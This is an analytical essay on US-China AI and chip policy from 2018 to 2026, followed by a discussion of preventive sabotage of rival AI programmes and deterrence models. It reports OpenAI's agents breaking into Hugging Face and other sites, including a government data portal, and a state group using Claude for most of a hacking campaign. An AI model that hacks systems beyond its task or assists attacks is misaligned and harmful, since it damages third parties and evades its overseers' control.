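We can't assign fixed shares of an outcome to causes that reinforce each other, but we can still ask whether a particular decision would have been made without a given event. About a dozen US and Chinese decisions since 2018 on AI, or on the chips and minerals behind it, are documented well enough for this test. If officials were already working on a measure before the event, the event probably changed the measure's timing more than its content.

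The last column of the table is a judgement about what would have happened without the event in the third column.

| Decision | Balance as officials saw it | Event in the weeks before | Official reason | In preparation before the event? | Likely result without the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018: US bans supplies to ZTE | China dependent on American chips | ZTE caught in a lie | Breach of a settlement | No | No ban that spring |
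| May 2019: US blacklists Huawei | Huawei strong in 5G | Trade talks break down | National security, Iran sanctions | Partly | A later listing |
| October 2022: US restricts AI chips | US well ahead | None that fits | National security | Yes | The same |
| April 2025: US restricts Nvidia's H20 | US lead shrinking | Tariff war | Possible use in Chinese supercomputers | Yes | Much the same |
| April and October 2025: China restricts rare earths | China dominant in rare earths, behind in chips | New US tariffs, then a wider US blacklist | National security | Probably | Later or narrower controls |
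| July and December 2025: US reopens Nvidia sales | US still ahead | Trade truces | Preserving US leadership | Nvidia had lobbied for it | Probably no reopening that year |
| April 2026: US accuses Chinese actors of distillation | China a few months behind | Complaints by US companies | Copying of American models | Unclear | A similar accusation later |
| May 2024: talks in Geneva | US ahead | None | Shared risks | Agreed in 2023 | The same |
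| May 2026: US explores an emergency channel | US lead growing | Mythos | Need for communication | An idea from 2023 | No discussion that month |
| September 2026: dialogue and incident channel | Gap narrow | Breaches by OpenAI's agents | Shared risks | Yes | Probably a similar agreement |
| November 2026: US restricts remote use of chips | US ahead | Nvidia scandal | Closing a loophole | Yes | A later or weaker rule |

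### ZTE and Huawei

In 2017 ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, admitted illegally shipping American technology to Iran and North Korea. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff involved, and banned American companies from supplying it for seven years. ZTE relied on American chips and soon halted most of its business. This is the clearest example of a trigger in the table, because the department would not have imposed the ban that spring without the lie. The way the dispute ended also fits the trigger explanation. Trump intervened on ZTE's behalf, and in July the department lifted the ban in exchange for a $1 billion fine and new management.

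American suspicion of Huawei went back at least to a 2012 congressional report, and by 2019 the company was a leading supplier of equipment for 5G mobile networks. Trade talks between the United States and China broke down in May 2019. Within days the US government put Huawei on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may supply only with a licence. Officials cited alleged violations of sanctions on Iran, but prosecutors had already filed those charges in January. The breakdown of the talks removed a reason for holding back, because the government no longer had a trade deal to protect, but it gave officials neither a pretext nor new information about Huawei.

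### The chip controls of October 2022

The United States had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said it now needed "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Three weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule that tightened these controls, gives national security as the reason for the original ones.

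This decision has no obvious trigger. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of November, after the decision. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August, and China responded with large military exercises. But the bureau had already begun sending restrictive letters to makers of chip machinery, and a national commission on AI had recommended tighter controls on it in March 2021. The controls would probably have come out at about the same time without her visit.

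This is the best case for the structural explanation, even though American models were well ahead and China was not expected to overtake them soon. Sullivan was concerned about the future, because chips that China bought in 2022 would train its models for years afterwards. His speech changed how large a lead the United States wanted, which a government can do without any change in the balance of capability. A researcher who looked only at the measured gap would have had no reason to expect new controls that autumn.

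### Nvidia's sales to China

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to stay within earlier export limits. The administration cited the risk that China would use the chip in supercomputers. Officials had discussed restricting the H20 since January, the month of the DeepSeek shock, so the tariff war that broke out in April probably wasn't the cause. In July, during a trade truce, the administration agreed to let H20 sales resume. In December Trump approved sales of the H200, whose rated processing performance is more than six times the H20's.

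The structural explanation does not easily account for this reversal. By Epoch AI's measure, China's lag had been shrinking since mid-2024, so Washington relaxed its controls while China was catching up. The official reason doesn't explain the reversal either. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) says it moved H200-class chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review because the United States needs to maintain its "technological superiority", but Sullivan had defended restrictions on much the same ground.

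Officials with the same goal can choose opposite policies because they disagree about the effects of chip sales. *Scoop* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, largely persuaded Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that selling older chips would keep China dependent on American technology and discourage it from developing its own. Sullivan's approach was based on the assumption that the chips would mainly help China build better AI. Fear of being overtaken can support either policy, so it alone does not predict which one a government will choose.

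Chinese buyers showed little interest in the H200. The treasury secretary described a "paucity of orders" and attributed it to China's efforts to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Infobae's *Donald Trump y Xi Jinping acordaron mantener el control humano* (2026) reports that Nvidia said in the same week that it had stopped shipping chips in the H200's family to China.

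### China's rare-earth controls

China mines and refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and chip-making equipment. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, Beijing began requiring licences to export seven of them. On 9 October, it extended its controls to some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths and announced case-by-case review of exports for making advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses.

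China's October rare-earth controls came nine days after Washington published the Affiliates Rule, which extended American restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies on the Entity List (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Trump responded to the controls by threatening an extra 100 per cent tariff. He and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, and each government suspended its new rule for a year.

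Two Chinese measures came within days of two American ones, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The American measures probably determined the timing of the Chinese ones but not their content, because nine days is very little time to write export rules covering foreign manufacturers. Beijing seems to have had the controls ready and waited for an occasion to use them. Without the Affiliates Rule, it would probably have kept them for a later dispute. The case resembles Pleiku, except that Beijing was also responding to a real new restriction. It also shows that a structural measure by one side can trigger action by the other.

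### Distillation

American companies had been accusing Chinese developers of distillation since January 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The White House memo followed in April. According to the Los Angeles Times, the White House also claimed in the memo that copying strips out a model's safeguards, and some officials worry that China will need less computing power to compete if it can copy American models.

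That worry makes distillation a dispute about relative capability, since copying would weaken the chip controls Washington relies on. The complaints had built up over more than a year, and the memo doesn't seem to have depended on any single event. The accusation didn't prevent talks, since within weeks the White House was exploring an emergency channel with Beijing.

### The Nvidia scandal and the rule on remote access

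The chip rule of 16 November 2026 followed a scandal involving Nvidia's Huang, and at first looks like a response to it. On 8 November Huang admitted to Nvidia's staff that he had been unfaithful to his wife, and on 12 November he resigned. News reports had linked him to Alice Huang (no relation), whom some American intelligence officials suspected of working for China. She had run Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out the computing power of Nvidia chips and is under criminal investigation on suspicion of diverting chips to China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Investigators had not concluded whether Alice Huang was a spy, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

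The rule closes a gap that was much older than the scandal. American controls covered shipments of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly the computing power of 760 H200 chips. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) adds that overseas data centres serving these companies must identify their end users, and that chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face new licensing requirements.

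Officials and legislators had been working on the problem for some time. The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. Republican congressman Michael Lawler introduced a bill on remote access in 2025, and the House passed it. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reported that by late August 2026 the administration was already working on its own rule.

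The delay came from inside the government. Caputo and Curi's sources say Trump approved action against chip diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Lutnick's Commerce Department stalled each time. At the third meeting Lutnick reportedly warned that the curbs would "start a trade war with China". The Treasury and the National Security Council eventually wrote the rule, and Commerce issued it. The sources are unnamed officials, some of them plainly annoyed with Lutnick, and his department denied that Treasury Secretary Bessent had confronted him.

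The scandal seems to have been necessary for the timing of the rule but not for the policy itself. If the newspapers had never reported the affair, the investigation, the House bill and Trump's first two approvals would still have happened. But those approvals had produced no action in six months, and a summit with Xi due on 19 November gave officials another reason to wait, so the rule would probably have come later or in a weaker form.

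Supposing that the affair never happened changes more than supposing that it was never reported. Senior officials had received a classified memo about Huang's relationship in May, so the intelligence may have contributed to Trump's first approval. Even so, the affair exposed a weakness in American controls and did not suggest that China had become more capable. Bessent said after the summit that American laboratories held a "substantial" lead, and by late November there were reports that China might be falling further behind.

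### A hostile incident that changed little

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The attackers broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points.

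If Anthropic's attribution is right, the espionage campaign was the only incident discussed here in which one government used AI to attack organisations abroad. A congressional committee called a hearing, but no important new restriction on China followed, and Trump approved the H200 sales 25 days after Anthropic's report. It is hard to find a decision that would have gone differently without the campaign.

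This counts against the view that hostile incidents drive confrontation whenever they occur. It is also a problem for the view that incidents matter when a government fears for its position, because Washington had been openly worried about Chinese AI since January. The second view could still hold if the administration felt secure that autumn, but showing this would require independent evidence.

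The trade truce is a simpler explanation. Trump and Xi had agreed to it two weeks before Anthropic's report, and a harsh response would have put it at risk. The attack was also modest by the standards of cyber-espionage, which governments practise constantly and seldom punish with trade measures. And because the accusation came from a company, the US government could ignore it more easily than one of its own.

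### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold the first AI talks when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. Their governments were repairing the damage from two earlier incidents, neither involving AI, that had led them to talk less. Beijing had cancelled several military dialogues after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken had postponed a trip to Beijing after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023.

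Washington had also tightened its chip controls a month before Woodside, and this was part of the reason the talks in Geneva in May 2024 went badly. The two leaders nevertheless agreed in Lima that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, which Sullivan described to the Los Angeles Times as "a breaking of the seal". About two weeks after the Lima meeting, Washington tightened its chip controls again, and the next day Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Neither measure undid the nuclear understanding, but the dialogue lapsed under Trump, although Sullivan had urged the incoming team to continue it.

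### Mythos as both event and shift

The discussions in May 2026 came after alarm over Mythos. Its release was both an event and an increase in the American lead, so the counterfactual test works poorly on it, but we can compare it with cases that had only one of these features. No talks followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025, which moved the frontier without causing comparable alarm about cyberattacks, or the 2025 espionage campaign, a cyber incident that did not change the balance.

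Unlike the other two, Mythos had abilities that threatened computer systems in both countries. Officials in Washington probably feared what such a model could do in anyone's hands, including by accident. Fear of being overtaken cannot easily explain their alarm, since the model was American. A leading country may also fear that others will soon copy its technology, but a hotline does little to prevent that.

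The Los Angeles Times traces the idea for the channel to Woodside, so Mythos revived a proposal that the Trump administration had ignored. The Nvidia scandal later had a similar effect, giving new force to a plan that officials already had. A summit was also days away, and governments usually want something to announce at one. Without Mythos, the White House would probably not have chosen AI safety as the topic. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the newspaper that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI.

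Washington's chip policy did not soften. On 31 May the Bureau of Industry and Security told exporters that Chinese companies still needed licences for advanced chips, even at sites outside China. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes that this requirement dated from November 2023, so the bureau was clarifying an existing rule rather than reacting to Mythos. In June Bessent said America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

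### The summer breaches and the September agreement

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and the company also acknowledged that its agents had hacked into other websites, including an Australian government data portal. Although these were not attacks by one government on the other, they mattered to diplomats because a future incident could be mistaken for one. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes researcher Christopher LaRoche, who pointed out that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government could assure the other that the attack was not deliberate.

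Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the talks that prepared the September agreement. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that the two sides had discussed AI during their trade consultations. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for AI incidents.

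The breaches probably made the agreement easier to reach and more clearly about accidents, but they are less likely to have caused it. The White House had been looking for a channel since May, and the leaders had already planned a September summit. But four months had passed without a deal, and the breaches were real cases of runaway agents, a danger that Chinese officials in Geneva had dismissed as academic. They are the most plausible reason for Beijing's change of attitude, though Chen Yixin's September essay suggests that Beijing was at least as worried about deliberate hacking with American models.

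Washington was still worried about its lead when it agreed to talk. In *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026), published less than two weeks before the talks, Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away in AI. Kyle Chan of Brookings, by contrast, told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more leeway to approve discussions. If Chan is right, the balance of capability also affects whether an alarming event leads to talks. The same breaches might have led to calls for faster AI development if Trump had thought that the United States was losing.

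### November 2026

In his speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) notes that he gave no start date for the incident channel and no details of how alerts would work.

Washington imposed restrictions and negotiated with Beijing in the same fortnight. In mid-November it signed a declaration with nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and India, to protect the AI supply chain. Etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026) reported China's objection to "small circles", made by its foreign ministry, on 16 November, the day the remote-access rule came out. Three days later Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued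 efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent then announced that both leaders wanted people involved in any military decision that uses AI, but VOA found no mention of this in the written statements after the meeting.

In the September agreement, the two governments also promised another exchange by November. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that they had confirmed a session for the 27th and were preparing it through their trade talks. It is unclear whether the session went ahead. The newspaper counts the September discussions as the first round. But when a reporter asked China's foreign ministry on 8 October when the first meeting would take place, the spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn.

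### Do restrictions follow capability and talks follow incidents?

American policy from 2022 to 2026 roughly fits a pattern in which concern about capability leads to restrictions and alarming incidents lead to talks. Concern about China's future capability motivated the 2022 controls, the H20 restriction, the distillation memo and the remote-access rule. Alarm over Mythos and the agents preceded the two moves towards a channel for talks.

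There are several counterexamples. The ZTE ban was a restriction that followed an incident, and the Geneva meeting took place without one. The 2025 espionage campaign led to neither talks nor restrictions, while Pelosi's visit and the balloon led to fewer talks. China imposed its rare-earth controls days after American measures. The reopening of Nvidia's sales shows that a narrowing gap doesn't always lead to restrictions.

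Most of the exceptions involving talks make sense if we separate hostile incidents from shared dangers. Contact became harder when one government blamed the other, as happened over Taiwan and the balloon. Talking was easier when an American company's model or agents frightened both governments, because neither had to admit fault or demand an apology. This pattern rests on very few cases, and we don't know whether it would hold if an AI accident in one country did serious damage in the other.

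Trade diplomacy explains some decisions better than shifts in AI capability or incidents do. The breakdown of trade talks preceded the Huawei listing, and truces preceded the reopening of Nvidia's sales. Every step towards AI talks came at or just before a meeting of the two leaders, in Woodside, Lima, Beijing, Washington or Shenzhen. A summit gives officials a deadline, and AI safety may be easier to agree on than tariffs or chips.

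But a summit alone does not put AI on the agenda. Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025 and settled a dispute over rare earths without setting up an AI channel. Seven months later, with Mythos in the news, the White House went into the Beijing summit looking for one. Alarm over Mythos seems to have made AI a subject for the talks, while the summit determined when they took place. Diplomacy should not get too much credit, however, since Washington issued the remote-access rule three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen.

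## Preventive attack on a rival's AI programme

The structural explanation's boldest prediction is that a state will attack its rival's AI programme rather than be overtaken. American and Chinese conduct since 2018 does not yet support this, because neither government is publicly known to have wrecked the other's AI systems. Some strategists now want to plan for the possibility. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Jacob Stokes urges Washington to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He includes military strikes on Chinese data centres among the options.

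A preventive attack could range from sabotage to general war. A saboteur who corrupts a training run might delay the rival by a few weeks, and the public might never hear of it. A missile strike on a data centre would be impossible to hide. General war between nuclear powers could destroy both countries. We can therefore infer little about whether leaders would approve sabotage from evidence that they would avoid war.

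### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known argument about such attacks is that the threat of them could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. In Delaney's summary of their reasoning, great powers will fear for their survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone, so they will use force to stop it, with cyberattacks on its data centres or even physical strikes on its computing and energy supply. If every state expects this, none will try to build it alone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

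Delaney separates the claim that the great powers are already in this situation from the claim that they should try to make it more stable. Critics tend to conflate the two, but a person can accept the first and still think the policy reckless. He also points out that the logic applies to any pair of rivals. Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it has little hope of competing in any other way, and an understanding between Washington and Beijing would not change that.

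The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name suggests. Nuclear retaliation would destroy the attacker's country, while sabotage mainly takes away the project. Suppose a superintelligence project costs 1 and would be worth 10 if it succeeded. A state that risks only the project will give it up only if it thinks the chance of successful sabotage is above 90 per cent. If success would be worth 100, the figure rises to 99 per cent. So the more valuable the project, the more reliable the sabotage has to be. If sabotage also led to a confrontation with losses of 5, a chance above 60 per cent would be enough to deter the state from a project worth 10. Much of the deterrence would then come from the danger of escalation, which is also the main objection to the scheme.

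The threat also has to be credible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes what a regime based on threats of sabotage would need. Governments would have to announce red lines that others can monitor, such as training a model with some advanced level of cyber ability. They would need the means and the will to carry out the threat, perhaps repeatedly. Security at the leading AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing the models, but weak enough for a foreign government to see what was happening and interfere.

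Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest drawing a red line at AI research that runs without people, with each generation of systems building the next. This line is at least tied to the danger they fear. But Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had already begun to speed up the building of better AI, so developers seem to be approaching the line gradually, inside their own offices. If Beijing waited for proof that Americans had crossed it, it might act too late, but acting on suspicion could mean attacking a company that was only automating its software testing.

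### Whether AI projects should be easy to attack

RAND, an American research institute that often works for the US government, has published several objections to MAIM. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, from a newsletter on the geopolitics of AGI, calls the idea compelling but rejects a world in which great powers threaten each other with preventive war to control AI. It proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) focus on resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, drawing on the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The obvious parallel is the missile submarine, which could survive a surprise attack and so left neither superpower with much to gain by attacking first.

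These proposals conflict with MAIM, which works only while AI projects remain easy to disrupt, because the RAND strategy would make them hard to disrupt. Partial protection could be worse than either leaving projects vulnerable or protecting them fully. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on threatening missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Spreading computing across many protected sites would help against missiles too, but a rival might interpret the construction as preparation for a bid for dominance.

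Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose partial solutions. They want governments to state in advance how they will respond to specific acts, build large data centres far from cities, and let each other see more of what they are doing. Clearer rules and better information would reduce misunderstanding. Remote sites would mean fewer deaths in an attack, but would also make leaders more willing to order one.

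The choice between making AI projects resilient to attack and keeping them fragile depends partly on which disaster seems worse. Someone who mainly fears war between the United States and China should prefer resilience, because it gives both sides less reason to attack. Someone who thinks the first superintelligence will probably escape human control has a reason to keep AI projects fragile, since resilience would protect the dangerous project too.

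### Four things a government would weigh

RAND researchers Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash examine when leaders would choose to attack. In passages quoted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, they identify four main variables: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, its downsides for the attacker, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. The pressure to attack is greatest when leaders expect AGI to quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, with lasting benefits for whoever develops it first.

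Experience so far should make leaders doubt that being first brings a lasting advantage. Chinese developers have matched each American advance within about four to 14 months, so a government that falls behind has had good reason to wait rather than attack. Slow adoption further reduces the pressure to attack, because a country can catch up while its rival is still learning to use the technology. CNAS similarly argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth or military strength, which might sometimes prove unworkable. AI that rapidly improved itself could change this, but a government would have to believe this was coming before seeing it happen.

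The effectiveness of an attack is even more doubtful. The victim can rebuild a data centre and restore a model from copies, so sabotage would have to continue for a long time. If the attacker carried out one successful operation every three months, and each set the leader back by a month, a follower seven months behind would need seven operations over 21 months to draw level. If each operation carried a 10 per cent risk of exposure, the chance of keeping all seven secret would be about 48 per cent. This estimate favours the attacker because it assumes that the follower keeps up its own pace. Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, so slowing American AI would probably slow China's as well.

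The attacker also has to weigh the consequences, from lost trade and alienated allies to nuclear retaliation. Burdette and Demelash suggest making an attack riskier by dispersing and protecting data centres and keeping spare capacity, so that development doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. The attacker would then have to hit many places at once, which would be much closer to war than a limited strike.

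Their last variable is what leaders expect from a stronger rival. They count excessive demands as well as armed conflict, so the fear of being bullied can be enough to prompt an attack. But a state may decide that it can live with being overtaken. Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900 and settled their disputes instead of fighting. In November 2026 Trump and Xi were publicly friendly, which is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that either considered war unavoidable.

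Clark concludes that the risk of conflict comes down to whether leaders believe in very powerful AI. He sees a dilemma for government advisers, since explaining what AI might do could make an attack more likely. His conclusion gives too much weight to the expected shift in capability. A president convinced of AI's importance but with no effective way to attack would probably speed up his own country's programme or try to steal the rival's. CNAS recommends that Washington prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China develops it first. Theft has an advantage over bombing for the state that is behind, because it gives that state a copy of the technology.

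### Preventing a monopoly or preserving one

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios in which the pressure to attack might lead to war. Burdette and Demelash think war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

Under MAIM, the state that is behind attacks the leader. Burdette and Demelash's finding suggests the more dangerous moment may come later, when the leader already has AGI and sees its rival about to get it too. This scenario is closer to Copeland's theory, in which the dominant state acts because it expects to decline.

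The difference is probably due to the other three variables, since the shift is the same size for both sides. If AGI would raise a country's chance of winning a war from 50 to 90 per cent, losing the monopoly would lower it from 90 back to 50. A state that has AGI knows what it can do, whereas its rival had to act on a forecast. The state with AGI may also have used it to improve its means of attack and its defences against retaliation, so that an attack would do it less harm and be more likely to work.

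The nearest historical case is the United States' monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. Some Americans called for a preventive war to keep the monopoly, but President Truman did not start one. He had few bombs in the early years and poor intelligence on targets, so the case is only modest evidence of how a state with better weapons and intelligence would act.

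After May 2025, Burdette and Demelash revised their working paper to compare the likelihood of preventive *attacks* rather than preventive *wars*. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, still applies "low" only to the probability of war. It leaves open how likely a government is to bomb one data centre without starting a wider war. Both versions deal with military force, so neither estimates the likelihood of covert sabotage by an intelligence agency.

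Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues have since listed preventive war as one of six ways AI could contribute to a major conflict, along with accidents, bad advice from AI systems and leaders seeking a distraction from unrest at home. According to RAND, they consider all six unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight provide further safeguards. These safeguards protect better against war than against a secret cyber operation, which leaders might choose because it seems manageable.

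### Nuclear weapons and mistaken fears

In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI would not end the mutual vulnerability created by nuclear weapons, because it would neither allow a state to destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a single strike nor provide a perfect defence against those that survived. In his view, even a country that AGI had made far richer and stronger could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one.

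The arithmetic supports him. If the attacker can destroy each of the defender's 200 warheads with 99 per cent reliability, two will survive on average, and the chance that none will is only about 13 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a reliability of about 99.97 per cent per warhead. These figures assume that each warhead's survival is independent of the others. An AI that could shut down the whole command network would change the calculation, but the defender can use decoys, move weapons at random, keep systems off computer networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. The attacker would also have to trust a plan that it could never test under real conditions.

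If Fearon is right, the state that is behind has less to fear, because its rival cannot conquer it. But his earlier argument implies that it still has some motive to attack, since a declining state may act to avoid a bad peace even if it expects no invasion. Nuclear weapons limit how bad that peace can become, but they deter sabotage less than war. Fearon worries more about other consequences of AGI, such as individuals and small groups acquiring weapons of mass destruction, or subversion campaigns that tear societies apart.

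Leaders who don't share Fearon's view might still attack because, as Karl Mueller warns, a mistaken belief about AI can be enough. A RAND policy exercise gives this some support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants called for a more aggressive response if they thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever had it first. That response would have required bypassing the US government's normal procedures. The participants were playing a game, and an aggressive response need not be an attack. Still, they all faced the same scenario, so the difference came from their beliefs about the technology.

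RAND's paper on preventive action against AI programmes, *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, argues that uncertainty about what AGI will be like may make the pressure to act especially strong, but may also discourage leaders from taking great risks to counter a danger of unclear size and timing. A cheap, deniable operation is easier to justify on weak evidence than a missile strike, so governments facing this uncertainty are probably more inclined towards sabotage and less towards war.

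Mueller sorts the ways of averting an attack into three groups: making it unlikely to succeed, threatening to retaliate, and offering the rival a better alternative. Retaliation works poorly against covert attacks because the victim may not know whom to punish. Secrecy also weakens deterrence under MAIM. Secret sabotage may delay a rival's project, but it does not deter the next one, since the rival may blame faulty software. To deter, the government responsible has to let the rival know who did it, and the rival's leaders will then face demands to respond.

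### Which assumptions lead to sabotage

Two RAND studies have modelled the race as a game between the United States and China, and they reach different results largely because they give the players different choices. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), each country can cooperate or sabotage the other. Philip Root begins with a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in this game both countries choose sabotage.

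The prediction of mutual sabotage depends on the assumption that sabotage goes largely unpunished, which is more plausible for covert operations than for missiles. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each country gains 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do, while a country that sabotages alone gains 4 and its victim gains nothing. Each country then does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, since 4 is better than 3 and 1 is better than nothing. But sabotaging a peaceful rival adds only one unit, so a country that expected to lose more than that through punishment would do better to leave such a rival alone.

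Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. The effect of repetition is surprising, because repeating a prisoner's dilemma usually makes cooperation easier. A player who cheats in one round can expect punishment in the next. The threat of punishment no longer deters cheating if a breakthrough could win the whole contest before the next round. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model when he includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control of AI.

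In the second model, from *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), the countries cannot attack each other. Each chooses between a normal pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. Exactly one country will build AGI and receive the larger benefit, and the other will receive a smaller one.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. AGI is worth 10 to the country that builds it and 4 to the other. A country that accelerates alone always wins, and two countries moving at the same pace have even chances. If the winner accelerated, both countries suffer some harm:

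| Harm to each country from rushed AGI | Neither accelerates | Both accelerate | One accelerates: winner, loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 each | 5 each | 8, 2 |
| 5 | 7 each | 2 each | 5, −1 |

When the harm is 2, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, and both end up with 5 when they could have had 7. When the harm is 5, each country does better by doing what it expects its rival to do. If the rival holds back, holding back yields 7 and accelerating yields 5, but if the rival accelerates, holding back yields −1 and accelerating yields 2. Abraham and her colleagues likewise find that countries race when the benefit of being first outweighs the perceived risk. When the risk is greater, countries may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable.

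Neither model shows whether sabotage is likely, since both start from assumed costs and benefits. In both, fear of a shared disaster can lead to restraint, while fear of the rival alone cannot. The models differ on what governments can do to each other, and the missing evidence on this point is hard to interpret because both countries would have reasons to conceal mutual sabotage if it were already under way.

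### The Chinese bomb, 1963–64

The United States has considered attacking a Chinese technology programme before. In the early 1960s American intelligence expected China to test a nuclear weapon within a few years, which alarmed President Kennedy. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate a ban on most nuclear tests, to find out whether Khrushchev would take action against the Chinese programme himself or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest.

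In April 1963 the US military chiefs listed options for stopping China's nuclear programme, ranging from diplomatic pressure to sabotage, blockade and air attack, including the use of a nuclear weapon. That September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, visited Washington and discussed landing commandos to attack Chinese nuclear sites.

Conditions for a preventive attack on China's nuclear programme were nearly ideal. The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none. China had also quarrelled with the Soviet Union, its only powerful ally. Negotiation could not prevent the expected shift in power, because China had no intention of giving up its programme.

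Yet Robert Johnson of the State Department's Policy Planning Council argued against an attack in an analysis that reached President Johnson's officials in 1964. His reasons were close to Burdette and Demelash's variables. He concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify great political damage or military risks. He also argued that the US government could not be confident that it knew of every important site, and that a successful attack would only delay China's programme.

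The doubts about intelligence were justified. In late August 1964 American analysts could see that a test site in western China was nearly ready, but they thought China lacked the material for a bomb and would probably not test one before the end of the year. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October. The analysts had expected it to use plutonium, and learned from the fallout that it had used enriched uranium, which they had not known China could produce enough of. An AI programme is even harder to inspect from a distance, because software doesn't release physical evidence, such as fallout, that other countries can collect.

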